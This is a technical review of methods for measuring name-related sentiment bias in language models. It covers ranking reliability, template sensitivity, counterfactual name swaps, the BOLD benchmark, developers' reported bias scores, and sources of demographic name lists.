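Only Bernie, Donald, Hillary and Johnny are in all four top tens. The 40 places went to 24 different names, 16 of which appear only once. Ryan ranked third in the main run but is in no other top ten, and neither is Lisa. Ryan's score in the main run may therefore be sampling noise rather than an effect of news about Paul Ryan.

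Four names in all four lists is far more than chance would produce, since random lists would hardly ever share even one. Across all 16 GPT-2 rankings, Hillary is in the top ten every time, Donald 14 times and Bernie 13. These rankings aren't fully independent, because the four models were trained on the same web text, but sampling error can't explain such regularity. The other models, GPT, TransformerXL and the two XLNets, each have no name that appears in all four of their top tens. The four XLNet-large names that stood out in the main run, Kyle, Rudy, Johnny and Sean, are missing from all three repeats.

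Shwartz and colleagues' description, "highly consistent", is fair for the politicians in GPT-2, the finding they cared about most, but wrong for most other positions in the rankings.

The repeat runs also provide evidence that noise doesn't explain all the variation. At 300 tokens, GPT2-small's scores have a mean of 0.242 and a spread of 0.104. With 50 completions per name, noise could produce a spread of at most 0.061, so about two thirds of the variance would have to come from real differences between names. The top-k run gives nearly the same proportion. However, the paper states the number of completions only for the main run. If the 300-token run used 17 per name, noise alone could have produced the spread of 0.104.

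The four runs are also not clean repetitions of one experiment. GPT2-small's mean is 0.339 in the main run but between 0.130 and 0.242 in the three repeats, and TransformerXL shows the same unexplained jump in the main run. Some of the reshuffling may therefore come from other changes between the runs. A researcher could isolate sampling noise by repeating the ranking with identical settings and a new random seed, or by splitting each name's 50 texts into halves and checking whether both halves rank the names in the same order.

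### Making a ranking more reliable

The obvious remedy is more completions. To detect a true difference $\delta$ between two names, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

completions per name. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and the $z$ terms are the matching points on the bell curve. With the usual 5 per cent risk and 80 per cent chance, the two terms are 1.96 and 0.84. At GPT2-small's mean, a difference of 0.05 then requires about 1,400 completions per name, or some 308,000 texts for 220 names. Correcting for all 24,090 possible pairs raises the requirement to about 5,600 per name. With 50 completions, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect between two names chosen in advance is 0.27, almost as large as the distance between Bernie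 and the average name.

Research on hiring suggests that even 1,000 observations per name may not be enough to rank names reliably. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) ranked the 76 first names in their résumé experiment by how often employers contacted the applicants, with roughly 1,100 applications per name. After they subtracted the noise, the spread between names was one percentage point, while the standard error for a single name could be as high as 1.5 points. They found no significant differences among names of the same race and sex, and concluded that race and sex explain nearly all the real variation between names.

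They therefore sorted the names into grades and allowed ties. Under their rule, one name ranks above another only if the probability that the order is right exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to getting a pair right relative to getting it wrong. They weighted a wrong order four times as heavily as a right one, so $\lambda$ was 1/4 and the threshold was 80 per cent. (The full procedure also has to keep the grades consistent across all pairs.) The 76 names fell into two grades, which matched the race the names suggested but not their sex. A name-completion study could also report grades, for example a small group of clearly negative names and one large group of ties.

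If a study does publish ranks, it can give each one a confidence interval. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, start from a test of every pair. Two scores $y_i$ and $y_j$ with standard errors $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ count as different only if

$$\frac{|y_i - y_j|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}} > q$$

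where $q$ is large enough to keep the risk of any false difference in the whole list at the chosen level. With scores sorted from lowest to highest, the best possible rank of an institution is one plus the number of institutions that score significantly lower. Its worst possible rank is the total minus the number that score significantly higher. In their small example, institution A differs from B and C, but B and C don't differ from each other. A's interval is rank 1 alone, while B and C each get ranks 2 to 3.

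For 220 names with standard errors of 0.067, two scores would have to differ by about 0.44 to count as different. A name would need a score below 0.18 to count as less negative than Bernie, and if the scores follow a bell curve, only three or four names in GPT2-small are that low. The interval for Bernie's rank, counting from the most negative name, would therefore run from 1 to about 217. The method is conservative, and setting the standard errors at their maximum makes it more so. Establishing Bernie's rank is also harder than showing that Bernie is more negative than average, which the data do support. Simpler intervals based on resampling are narrower, but Al Mohamad and colleagues point out that they often miss the true ranks when the true values are close together, as they probably are for most names.

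Another correction concerns the size of the differences. The names at the top of a list are partly there because their errors happened to be positive, so their scores tend to be too high. Shrinkage pulls every score toward the mean $\bar N$, and the noisier the data, the stronger the pull:

$$N_{\text{shrunk}}(x) = \bar N + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,\bigl(N(x) - \bar N\bigr)$$

Shrinkage would reduce Bernie's 0.619 to 0.38 with noise at its ceiling, or to 0.47 with the lower noise estimate. When all names have the same number of completions, shrinkage leaves their order almost unchanged. This simple version assumes that the real differences follow a bell curve. GPT-2 seems to have a few very unusual names and many similar ones, so the formula probably lowers Bernie's value too much. Kline and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the shape of the distribution from the data.

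Comparisons between groups need one more step, because names and stubs are themselves samples. A researcher who picks 18 names for a group wants to draw a conclusion about all the names like them, and other names would have given another result. A statistical model with random effects includes this uncertainty. If each group has $K$ names, each name goes into the same $T$ stubs, and the language model writes $m$ completions for each combination, the squared standard error of the group gap is

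$$SE_{\text{gap}}^2 = \frac{2\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\kappa^2}{T} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{KTm}$$

Here $\tau$ is the real spread between names within a group, $\kappa$ is how much the gap varies from stub to stub, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual ratings. More completions shrink only the last term. If $\tau$ is 0.05, each group has 18 names, and the stub makes no difference, then fifty completions per name give a standard error of about 0.028, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.017. The 2020 ranking used a single stub, so $\kappa$ cannot be estimated from it.

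### How much a harmless change of wording matters

Shwartz and colleagues used the stub "[NAME] is a" for all their negativity rankings. They varied the length and the sampling method but not the wording, so their results can't show whether "[NAME] was a" or "[NAME] works as a" would have given the same order.

Evidence from related tests suggests that it might not. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took sentence templates from established bias tests and reworded them by hand. They changed the tense or punctuation, replaced words with synonyms, or switched between active and passive. They kept only the versions that most of a small group of experts accepted. They tested RoBERTa, which they trained further for three of their four tasks.

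The sentiment test compared the model's ratings of sentences about men and women. Of 40 rewordings of the seven original templates, 13 changed the verdict. In nine cases a significant difference in favour of men disappeared, in three such a difference appeared where the original had none, and in only one did the difference reverse, so its direction was fairly stable. A verdict counts as changed if the result crosses the significance threshold, even if the size of the gap barely moves.

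Results varied more in a fill-in-the-blank test whose template is close to a name stub. With "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 21.7 per cent of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 66.5 per cent, while "can be described as" lowered it to 6.1 per cent. For negative traits, the figures were 21.1, 71.0 and 2.7 per cent respectively. A researcher who used only one of these templates could have reported a strong association in either direction. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which covers a wider set of models, reports consistent findings.

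Text generation has a similar problem. When Akyürek and colleagues tried a second published set of prompts on GPT-2, the toxicity ratio between texts about women and men at ten tokens rose from 1.07 to 1.27. The ratios also depended on how many completions they counted. Texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans were 1.32 times as toxic as those about European Americans when they counted only the most toxic of 20 completions per prompt, but 1.05 times as toxic when they counted the ten most toxic.

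Averaging over many stubs helps only if their effects differ and partly cancel out. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, describe an effect that might not cancel. They inserted words for race into sentences and had models, including Llama and Mistral versions, classify the sentiment. Most of the models they had trained for the task wrongly rated positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when they mentioned White people. They suggest, but haven't confirmed, that this happens because American writers seldom state that someone is White, which makes a phrase like "White president" unusual in the training text. Stubs with given names avoid the odd phrasing because everyone has a name, but a very rare name might be similarly unusual.

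In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose using harmless rewording as the baseline for any test that swaps a demographic detail. They gave an eight-billion-parameter model 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's sex should make no difference. Swapping the sex changed 14.9 per cent of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence, which changed about the same share of tokens, changed 14.1 per cent. The difference could easily be chance, but without the baseline the first figure would look like a serious bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4 per cent for the swap and 6.0 per cent for the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference. The two edits need to change similar amounts of text because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers.

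They also reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of patient descriptions followed by yes-or-no questions about care. The original study had concluded that the patient's gender and the style of writing influenced models. When they compared these effects with the paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five concerned exaggerated, colourful language in the smaller of two models, and none concerned gender.

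A separate check on the same data shows why controlling for sampling noise isn't enough. Yang and colleagues asked the unchanged question ten times and compared the variation in the answers with the effect of each edit. The effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two checks use different statistics, so the paraphrase baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2. Still, a name ranking built from thousands of completions of one stub would pass the sampling check without testing the effect of wording.

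Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study, which had found that GPT-2 Large was more likely to deny pain treatment to some patients, especially Asian men, when descriptions differed in race, gender and name. They found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. In four of those five, paraphrasing the description also had a significant effect.

Some bias is still detectable against the baseline. In short professional biographies, changing the person's gender to female made two recent models less likely to answer "professor" rather than "nurse". The shift was about half a unit of log-odds, highly significant, and in the expected direction. But it was so small relative to the models' confidence that hardly any answers changed, so counting changed answers would have suggested almost no bias.

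The biographies also show a weakness in comparing 14.9 with 14.1 per cent, because those rates count changes in any direction. The two rates could be equal even if paraphrases changed answers at random and gender swaps changed them consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues add that paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning, which makes the baseline too strict, and that a result no larger than the baseline doesn't prove there is no effect. Some of their tests used only 100 cases.

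Their most sensitive measures compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't work for free text. But a negativity score has a direction, so the same reasoning applies. A researcher could write ten or so harmless variants of the stub, score every name on each, and measure how much each name's distance from the mean changes between variants. That variation, together with the sampling error, is the noise floor. Nobody has tested whether Donald and Hillary would stay above it in GPT-2, but the surname experiment gives some reason to expect they would, since both names kept suggesting the politician whatever the prompt.

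## Comparing groups of names instead of single names

A study that compares groups averages over many names, so an unlucky sample for one name has little effect on the result, and the exact rank of Donald or Lisa doesn't matter. Some researchers put different ordinary names into identical stubs, as in the ranking studies. Others start from published sentences about real people and group the people by gender or race.

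### DeepMind's name swap

Huang, Zhang and colleagues used swaps in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019), about a year before Shwartz and colleagues presented their ranking. The team, mostly from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained two TransformerXL models, a smaller one on Wikipedia articles and a larger one on 14.6 million English news articles. They also tested the largest GPT-2 model.

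They chose 17 male and 17 female names that are common in the United States and wrote ten stubs, including "My coworker, [NAME], is a" and "In this movie, [NAME] is". Each model generated 1,000 completions of up to 50 tokens for each name in each stub at temperature 1, for a total of 340,000 texts per model. The 2020 ranking used one-twentieth as many completions per prompt.

Two of the ten stubs contain a pronoun, so they don't isolate the effect of the name. In "[NAME] is known for his/her", replacing Jake with Emily also replaces "his" with "her", and either change could alter the completion.

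Huang and colleagues scored every text with three programs, in case one of them was biased. The first was Google's commercial sentiment service. The second was a version of the language model BERT, trained further on the Stanford film-review sentences. The third counted opinion words. If a text has $p$ positive and $n$ negative words from a fixed list, its score is $p/(p+n)$, or 0.5 if it has none. The word counter correctly classified only 69.6 per cent of a set of film-review sentences, compared with 92.7 per cent for BERT, but it has no learned associations with names. Scores run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the reverse of a negativity score.

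### The distance between two sets of scores

The 1,000 scores for one prompt form a distribution, with some texts near 0, some near 1 and many in between. Huang and colleagues wanted to compare whole distributions because a user of a sentiment scorer often picks a cutoff and treats every text above it as positive, and someone who tests a model usually doesn't know what that cutoff will be.

For any cutoff $\tau$, one can compare the share of completions above it for name $a$ with the share for name $b$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average difference between these shares over all cutoffs from 0 to 1:

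$$W_1(P_a, P_b) = \int_0^1 \bigl|\Pr(S_a > \tau) - \Pr(S_b > \tau)\bigr|\,d\tau$$

Here $P_a$ is the distribution of scores for name $a$, and $S_a$ is the score of a completion drawn from it at random. When both names have $n$ completions, there is an easier way to get the same number. Sort both lists of scores, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and average the gaps:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\bigr|$$

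The table works this out for two invented pairs of names with four completions each.

| Name | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gap between A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | **0.1** |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap between C and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0** |

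The distance between A and B is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1, which is also the difference between their means. A single cutoff at 0.5 would show no difference, since each name has two scores above it.

C and D have the same mean, but the distance between them is 0.5 because every text about C is bland, while half the texts about D are glowing and half are hostile. Comparing means would not show this difference, although a person called D has good reason to object to the hostile texts.

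The distance is never smaller than the difference between the means. The two are equal when one name's sorted scores are at least as high as the other's at every position, as with A and B.

The distance does not show direction, since swapping the scores of A and B leaves it at 0.1. If a report says only that male and female names are 0.1 apart, readers can't tell whether the model writes worse things about men or about women, and with a pattern like that of C and D the answer may be neither. The report therefore needs to give the signed difference in means as well as the distance.

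Chance also makes the distance too large. Even if a model treats two names exactly alike, the sorted scores from two samples of its completions will differ slightly. Errors of this kind tend to cancel when differences of means are averaged over many comparisons, because they are positive as often as negative. A distance counts every gap as positive, so chance pushes all the distances upward, and averaging thousands of them doesn't remove the error. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution will on average be about 0.014 apart, and two samples of 50 about 0.063.

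A simple remedy is to pool the completions for two names, split them at random into two sets, and measure the distance between the sets' sentiment scores. Repeating this many times shows what distance to expect if the name made no difference. Huang and colleagues instead compared models with one another, which is reasonable as long as the scores vary about equally in each model, since chance then adds a similar amount to every result.

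### From pairs of names to groups

Huang and colleagues combined the distances in two ways. Their individual fairness metric compares every name with every other name in the same stub:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b} W_1\bigl(P_a^m, P_b^m\bigr)$$

$K$ is the number of names, $M$ is the number of stubs, and $P_a^m$ is the distribution of scores for name $a$ in stub $m$. With 34 names there are 561 pairs, so the ten stubs give 5,610 distances to average. A value of zero would mean that swapping names never changes the distribution. Because the average includes every pair of names, it isn't a measure of gender bias. Nearly half of the pairs (272 of 561) consist of two male or two female names, so a model that treated Jake and Scott very differently would score badly even if it treated men and women alike.

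The group fairness metric pools all completions for a group, across names and stubs, and compares them with the completions for everyone:

$$G = \sum_{g} W_1\bigl(P_g, P_{\text{all}}\bigr)$$

Each gender contributes 170,000 scores. Because the two groups are the same size, the overall distribution is exactly halfway between the male and female distributions, and each group's distance from it is half the distance between the two. The sum of these distances is therefore the Wasserstein-1 distance between the male and female scores. Some later users of the metric divide the sum by the number of groups, which would halve the result here, so values from two studies may not be comparable.

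With so many texts, chance differences between completions hardly affect $G$, but the choice of names still does. Pooling can also hide opposite effects. If men's names got more negative completions with the coworker stub and women's names got more negative ones with the film stub, the two differences might cancel in $G$, though not in $I$.

Huang and colleagues drew the names from different ethnic groups but sorted them only by gender. The male list has names such as Connor, Wyatt and Bradley, then ends with Malik, Willie and Jamal. The female list runs from Molly and Amy to Diamond, Asia and Raven. Jamal was one of the African-American names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé audit, and the other five names at the ends of the lists were probably also chosen as African-American names.

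If each gender has the same racial mixture, the group metric can't detect a racial difference. A model could give all six of these names much worse completions than the other 28, and the male and female distributions would still coincide. The individual metric would rise, but it wouldn't show that race was the cause. The texts could still be compared by race, although six names would give only a rough estimate for one of the two groups.

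### What the name swaps found

Huang and colleagues published their fairness scores for names only as charts. Sentiment changed with the name in both of their own DeepMind models, as it did when they swapped countries or occupations. Across the three kinds of swap and the three scorers, GPT-2 had larger distances than the two DeepMind models in most cases. They suggested that its training on web text might be responsible, though GPT-2 also differs from the other two models in size and design.

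The charts don't show which gender received the more negative text. The bar heights also aren't comparable between scorers, because each scorer spreads its ratings differently. BERT's ratings tend toward the extremes, and a word counter gives 0.5 to every text without opinion words, so the same completions can produce a large distance with one scorer and a small one with another.

To see whether the scorers agreed with people, the researchers had volunteers label 100 randomly generated sentences as negative, neutral or positive. Two people read each sentence, and the researchers dropped any that either reader found partly positive and partly negative. The rank correlation with the human labels was 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for BERT and 0.67 for the word counter. (A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings put the sentences in the same order.) These figures are respectable for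 short machine-written texts, on which the human readers themselves agreed only moderately. But a scorer could agree well with people overall and still rate sentences about Jamal a little too low.

### Training the difference away

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the models fairer by penalising them during training when a sentence and its swapped version produced very different hidden states. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. If the hidden states after "Jake" and "Emily" are nearly the same, the completions will be too. In principle, the penalty could instead compare the scores of completions sampled for each sentence, but that would take far too much computation.

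After ordinary training, they continued to train each model on articles containing the names, with a penalty added to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{fairness}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the real next token, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts. They tried two versions of $L_{\text{fairness}}$. The embedding penalty compares the average of the last two layers of hidden states before and after the swap, using the cosine of the angle between them:

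$$L_{\text{fairness}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\bar h(x),\, \bar h(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the original text up to the name and $\tilde x$ is the same text with another name. It pushes the model to treat the two names as the same in every respect. The sentiment penalty is narrower. The researchers first trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from the hidden states, then penalised only differences in the features that this classifier uses. The model can still distinguish the names in other ways. Neither version used the test stubs during training, so the models couldn't simply memorise them.

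Both penalties reduced the individual and group distances, and larger weights usually reduced them further. Distances also fell when people rated the sentiment, though they rated text for a pair of occupations and a pair of countries instead of names. With 50 sentences per prompt, the distance between "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056, which is about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. The distance between Libya and Iceland fell from 0.291 to 0.155. This pair was a hard case because the researchers had picked the countries for producing unusually positive or negative text.

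The drawback is that completions fit their prompts less well. The table gives the results for names. "On topic" is the percentage of completions whose meaning is close enough to the prompt's, as measured by a separate program. "Name repeated" is the percentage that mention the name again.

| Penalty and weight | News model: on topic | News model: name repeated | Wikipedia model: on topic | Wikipedia model: name repeated |
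|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 28.0 | 33.1 | 53.5 |
| Embedding, 1 | 13.6 | 28.5 | 25.4 | 30.3 |
| Embedding, 10 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Embedding, 100 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| Sentiment, 10 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 47.6 |
| Sentiment, 100 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 29.9 | 49.0 |
| Sentiment, 1,000 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 11.1 |

With the heaviest embedding penalty, the Wikipedia model almost never mentioned the person again. If a model's text doesn't depend on the name, its sentiment will be the same for every name. In an extreme example involving occupations, a model with an embedding weight of 1,000 continued the prompts for "sheriff" and "designer" with almost the same rambling text about a car dealership or marketplace.

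This does not show up in perplexity, the usual quality measure, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Perplexity stayed between 17.8 and 18.1 for the news model and between 18.4 and 18.9 for the Wikipedia model. Anyone who judged the penalised models by perplexity and fairness alone would have thought the improvement had no downside.

The sentiment penalty offers the better trade-off because, at similar levels of individual fairness, it produced more relevant completions than the embedding penalty. On the news model, a weight of 10 had no measurable downside. A loss of relevance might not always matter for names, since a person's being called Claire should imply almost nothing about the rest of the text, whereas a text about a sheriff should mention the police. But a completion that starts with Claire and then drops her altogether is still bad, whatever its tone.

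### BOLD and its real people

Models may respond differently to artificial sentences such as "My coworker, Jamal, is a" than to ordinary prose. For this reason, *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a test collection from Amazon's Alexa division, uses prompts taken from Wikipedia. Each prompt is six to nine words long and consists of the first five words of a sentence plus the name or term of interest, as in "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who" and "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able".

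The collection has 23,679 prompts. Of these, 3,204 are about American film actors and actresses, and 7,657 are about European Americans, African Americans, Asian Americans, and Hispanic and Latino Americans. The rest concern professions, religions and political ideologies and don't test names. Because the prompts come from real Wikipedia sentences, the researchers could also score what the writers wrote next.

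They tested GPT-2, BERT, and CTRL, a model that takes a code for the style of text to write. They scored sentiment with VADER, which adds up word ratings, adjusts them with rules for context, and gives a number from −1 to 1. They counted texts at or below −0.5 as negative and those at or above 0.5 as positive. Before scoring, they replaced people's names with "Person" so that the names couldn't affect the scores. They also measured toxicity, regard, and emotions such as fear and joy.

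About 77 per cent of the texts in the gender part were neutral. Negative texts made up 6.9 per cent of those about actors and 4.7 per cent of those about actresses, a statistically significant difference. The shares of positive texts, 17.0 and 17.8 per cent, did not differ significantly. The share of negative texts by race was 8.2 per cent for African Americans, 7.5 for European Americans, 7.0 for Hispanic and Latino Americans and 4.9 for Asian Americans. These figures appear to pool the Wikipedia originals with the models' texts, so they don't describe any one model.

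Dhamala and colleagues concluded that there was a consistent bias against African Americans, since this group also had the most toxic texts and slightly worse regard. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Their significance test for sentiment covered all four racial groups at once, and the low figure for Asian Americans may account for much of the result. Their regard figures, reported separately for each source, differed little between Black and White Americans. The table gives the percentage of texts with negative regard.

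| Source of text | Men | Women | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7.4 | 5.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| BERT | 3.5 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| GPT-2 | 27.9 | 33.0 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 7.3 | 5.4 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| CTRL, opinion style | 10.8 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 33.2 |
| CTRL, thought style | 8.8 | 6.7 | 32.0 | 31.8 |

On this measure, the racial gap is 1.3 percentage points in Wikipedia and no more than 0.9 in any model, although every model except BERT wrote unfavourably about both groups more often than Wikipedia did. GPT-2 is the only source with worse regard for women than for men. A researcher who looked only at the pooled sentiment figures would have concluded that men were treated worse.

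The main difficulty with BOLD is that its names belong to real people. A model may have been trained on thousands of sentences about the musician Isaac Hayes, for example. Because the prompt gives a full name and the start of a biography, it really is about that person, so grounding is no longer a side effect. If the model's text about one group is more negative, the cause may be the group or what these particular people did, suffered or played on screen.

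Dhamala and colleagues addressed part of this problem by restricting the gender prompts to actors, so that differences between men's and women's professions wouldn't confuse the result. For race, they took people from Wikipedia's lists of African Americans, Irish Americans and so on with no such restriction, so the groups may well differ in profession and period. They also didn't use the same prompt with different names, which is how Huang and colleagues could attribute a difference to the name (or the pronoun).

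The Wikipedia baseline helps only a little. The original sentences had negative regard more often when they were about actors than when they were about actresses, and a model that learned from such sentences may reproduce the difference even if it has learned nothing about men and women beyond the facts. But Dhamala and colleagues cautioned against treating Wikipedia as a fair standard, because its writers are far from representative of society. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) repeats the warning. One could test BOLD's prompts with the names replaced by ordinary ones, which would keep the natural sentences and remove the famous people.

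### In developers' model reports

DeepMind used the group metric again in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its report on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model. The team applied it to countries, occupations, races and religions, but not to given names. They used about thirty stubs per category and 100 completions per prompt. They had also tried 800 completions, but found that this only made the result more precise for one particular wording, while adding stubs gave steadier trends. They scored the completions without the prompts so that words such as "Muslim" in a prompt would not affect the score. The Gopher report defines $G$ as an average over groups rather than a sum.

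Sentiment bias showed no clear trend with size across models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. "White" and "Black" both led to relatively negative text, and the typical words for "White" included "racist" and "privilege". The report's explanation is that writers seldom mention that someone is White unless race is the subject. Kohankhaki and colleagues later proposed a similar explanation for sentiment classifiers. Completions were slightly positive when the stub didn't mention race.

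The report also questions whether equal scores are the right goal. Completions about Syria contained words such as "flee" and "escape", and making them as positive as those about Iceland might omit real history. This objection is weaker for ordinary given names, since no recent event makes it reasonable to write more negative things about Emily than about Jake.

Meta used BOLD to evaluate its Llama 2 models. Its report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives mean VADER scores for 19 models from several developers. The table shows five of these models.

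| Model | Actors | Actresses | Asian Americans | African Americans | European Americans | Hispanic and Latino Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
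| ChatGPT | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Chat training raised the scores for actors more than for actresses. In the largest model, the gap shrank from 0.16 to 0.05. VADER rates the tone of a whole text, regardless of whom or what the pleasant words are about, so *Llama 2* goes too far in describing a positive score as positive sentiment toward the group in the prompt.

In all 19 models, actresses scored higher than actors, and European Americans had the lowest score of the four racial groups. The prompts may partly explain this uniformity. Meta scored each prompt together with its completion, so if Wikipedia's opening words about actresses are more positive, they raise the actresses' scores in every model. The models also learned from overlapping web text about the same celebrities. The table doesn't separate either influence from how the models write about women or European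 Americans in general.

The racial order in Meta's results looks like the opposite of Amazon's finding that African Americans received the most negative text. Different models and scoring rules could explain the difference. Both results could also hold for the same texts, because a group can have more texts below −0.5 and still have a higher mean if it also has more very positive texts. Meta published only the means, so readers can't check whether its texts fit both results.

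### Who still uses the two designs

No major developer appears to have published BOLD scores or name-swap distances for a leading model in 2025 or 2026. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that recent commercial releases often report only one bias benchmark, accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other tests of bias. A good BBQ result may therefore mean mainly that a model reasons well, and it does not measure the tone in which the model writes about people with different names.

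BOLD is still used in research and in smaller projects. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) used BOLD's race and gender prompts to check models for medical use, but replaced VADER with a newer sentiment classifier. *MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for finding compliance risks during model training, also uses BOLD and treats a score closer to zero as better.

That rule measures how close the sentiment is to neutral, not how equal it is between groups. The largest Llama 2-Chat model scores 0.44 for actors and 0.49 for actresses, while the base model scores 0.28 and 0.44. Under the rule, the chat model does worse, although its gap between the two groups is much smaller (0.05 against 0.16). A model that scored −0.1 for one group and 0.1 for another would do very well, even though the sentiment would be negative for one and positive for the other.

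Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) present *LangFair*, a free package from the American health company CVS Health for companies that want to test their own applications with the swap method. They argue that standard prompt collections reveal little about a particular product, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions around it, so their package starts from the user's own prompts. It finds words for gender or race, swaps them to create new versions of the prompts, collects the responses and computes a sentiment difference based on the work of Huang and colleagues. VADER is the default scorer, but users can substitute another.

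*Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), the companion paper, includes a code example that collects 25 responses per prompt from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google chat model. The DeepMind study used 40 times as many. Two sets of 25 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would be about 0.09 apart on average by chance, so a user with few prompts should check how much distance noise alone would produce before drawing conclusions. The sentiment value printed in the example, 0.001, is only an illustration, not a measurement of Gemini.

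This package automatically swaps words for gender and race, and users can add lists for other attributes. It skips the swap test if its automatic check finds no mention of a protected group in the prompts. The check could miss a prompt that contains "Lakisha" but no word for race or gender, so a company concerned about names should supply its own list of them.

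## What a name tells a model: the choice of name lists

Before comparing Black and White names, or men's and women's, a researcher has to decide which names belong to which group. The groupings vary by source, because some sources record the race or gender of people who have a name, while others record the race or gender that people assume when they read it.

### Where name lists come from

The US Social Security Administration publishes the number of babies of each sex given each name every year. These figures show whether a name is mostly male or female and when it was popular, but they don't include race. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) used the figures only to label names by sex, and took race from voter records. They point out that birth data can't be used to study names that people choose later, as many transgender people do.

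For race, Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, used data from mortgage lenders, which US law requires to collect applicants' race and ethnicity. Applications from 2007 and 2010, with 2.66 million first names in all, gave the racial make-up of 4,250 different names. Birth records would have left out people born abroad, about 13 per cent of the population, and states define race in different ways. But the mortgage data aren't representative of Americans either, since 82.3 per cent of applicants were White and only 4.2 per cent were Black.

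*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses the voter files of six Southern states, where people state their race when they register. Its list has about 136,000 first names. It excludes non-citizens and children, and the South has more Black and fewer Asian and Hispanic residents than the country overall. On average, 21.8 per cent of the registered voters were Black and 1.6 per cent were Asian.

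Surveys measure which race people associate with a name, and for names like Maurice and Jerome this can differ from the birth records. Elder and Hayes (2023) collected such ratings. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides pre-tested names for experiments.

A researcher can also use a language model to choose the names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) starts from the 1,000 most frequent voter-file names for each of five groups. It then uses an embedding model, which turns each name into a list of numbers, to measure the name's closeness to a reference point for each group. Each name's score is its closeness to its own group minus its closeness to the next nearest group. The 20 highest-scoring male and 20 highest-scoring female names per group make a list of 200.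 Such a list is good for testing whether a strong racial signal changes a model's answers, but it leaves out the less distinctive names that many people have.

### From counts to a probability

Most lists rest on the probability that a person with a given name belongs to a group. Bayes' rule calculates it from how common the name is within each group and how large the groups are:

$$P(g \mid n) = \frac{P(n \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_h P(n \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

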